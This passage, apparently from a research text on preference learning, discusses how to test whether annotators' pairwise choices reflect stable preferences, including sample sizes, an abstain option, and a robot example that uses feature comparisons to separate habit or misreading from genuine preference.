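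A standard sample-size formula gives about 75 pairs of answers of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Barreto and colleagues' bound implies that it is best to collect one answer each from as many people as possible, but then the test is impossible because nobody answers twice. A developer can collect most comparisons that way and ask a smaller group twice, as Saravanan and colleagues envisage. The two answers must be independent, because if someone remembers their first answer and repeats it to seem consistent, a random choice will look like a lasting preference.

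Some people have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotations range from stable preferences to answers that reflect no preference. Saravanan and colleagues therefore add the option not to choose. Their rule is to ask further questions when many people decline, to personalise when few decline and τ is high, and to treat the disagreement as noise when both are low. They tested the rule only on synthetic data that satisfied their assumptions.

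A high τ still doesn't prove that people want different things. Carla would choose near paths on both occasions if she misread the instructions the same way each time, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguity, differing interpretations and differing values among the causes of disagreement. The robot can separate some of these causes by showing Carla two paths that differ only in distance and asking which she prefers, which avoids any problem she has with steering. If she demonstrated near paths but now picks the far one, habit or skill probably explains her demonstrations. If she picks the near one, the robot can repeat the question with the laptop on a larger desk and then ask her directly whether she wants the cup close.

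Peng and colleagues already use feature comparisons to ask people about single features in this way. Merker and colleagues use comparisons to ask about features a teacher may have neglected. A robot could instead use them to ask about features whose fitted weights have opposite signs for different people. With Ana, Ben and Carla, it would ask about the laptop but not about the tilt of the cup.
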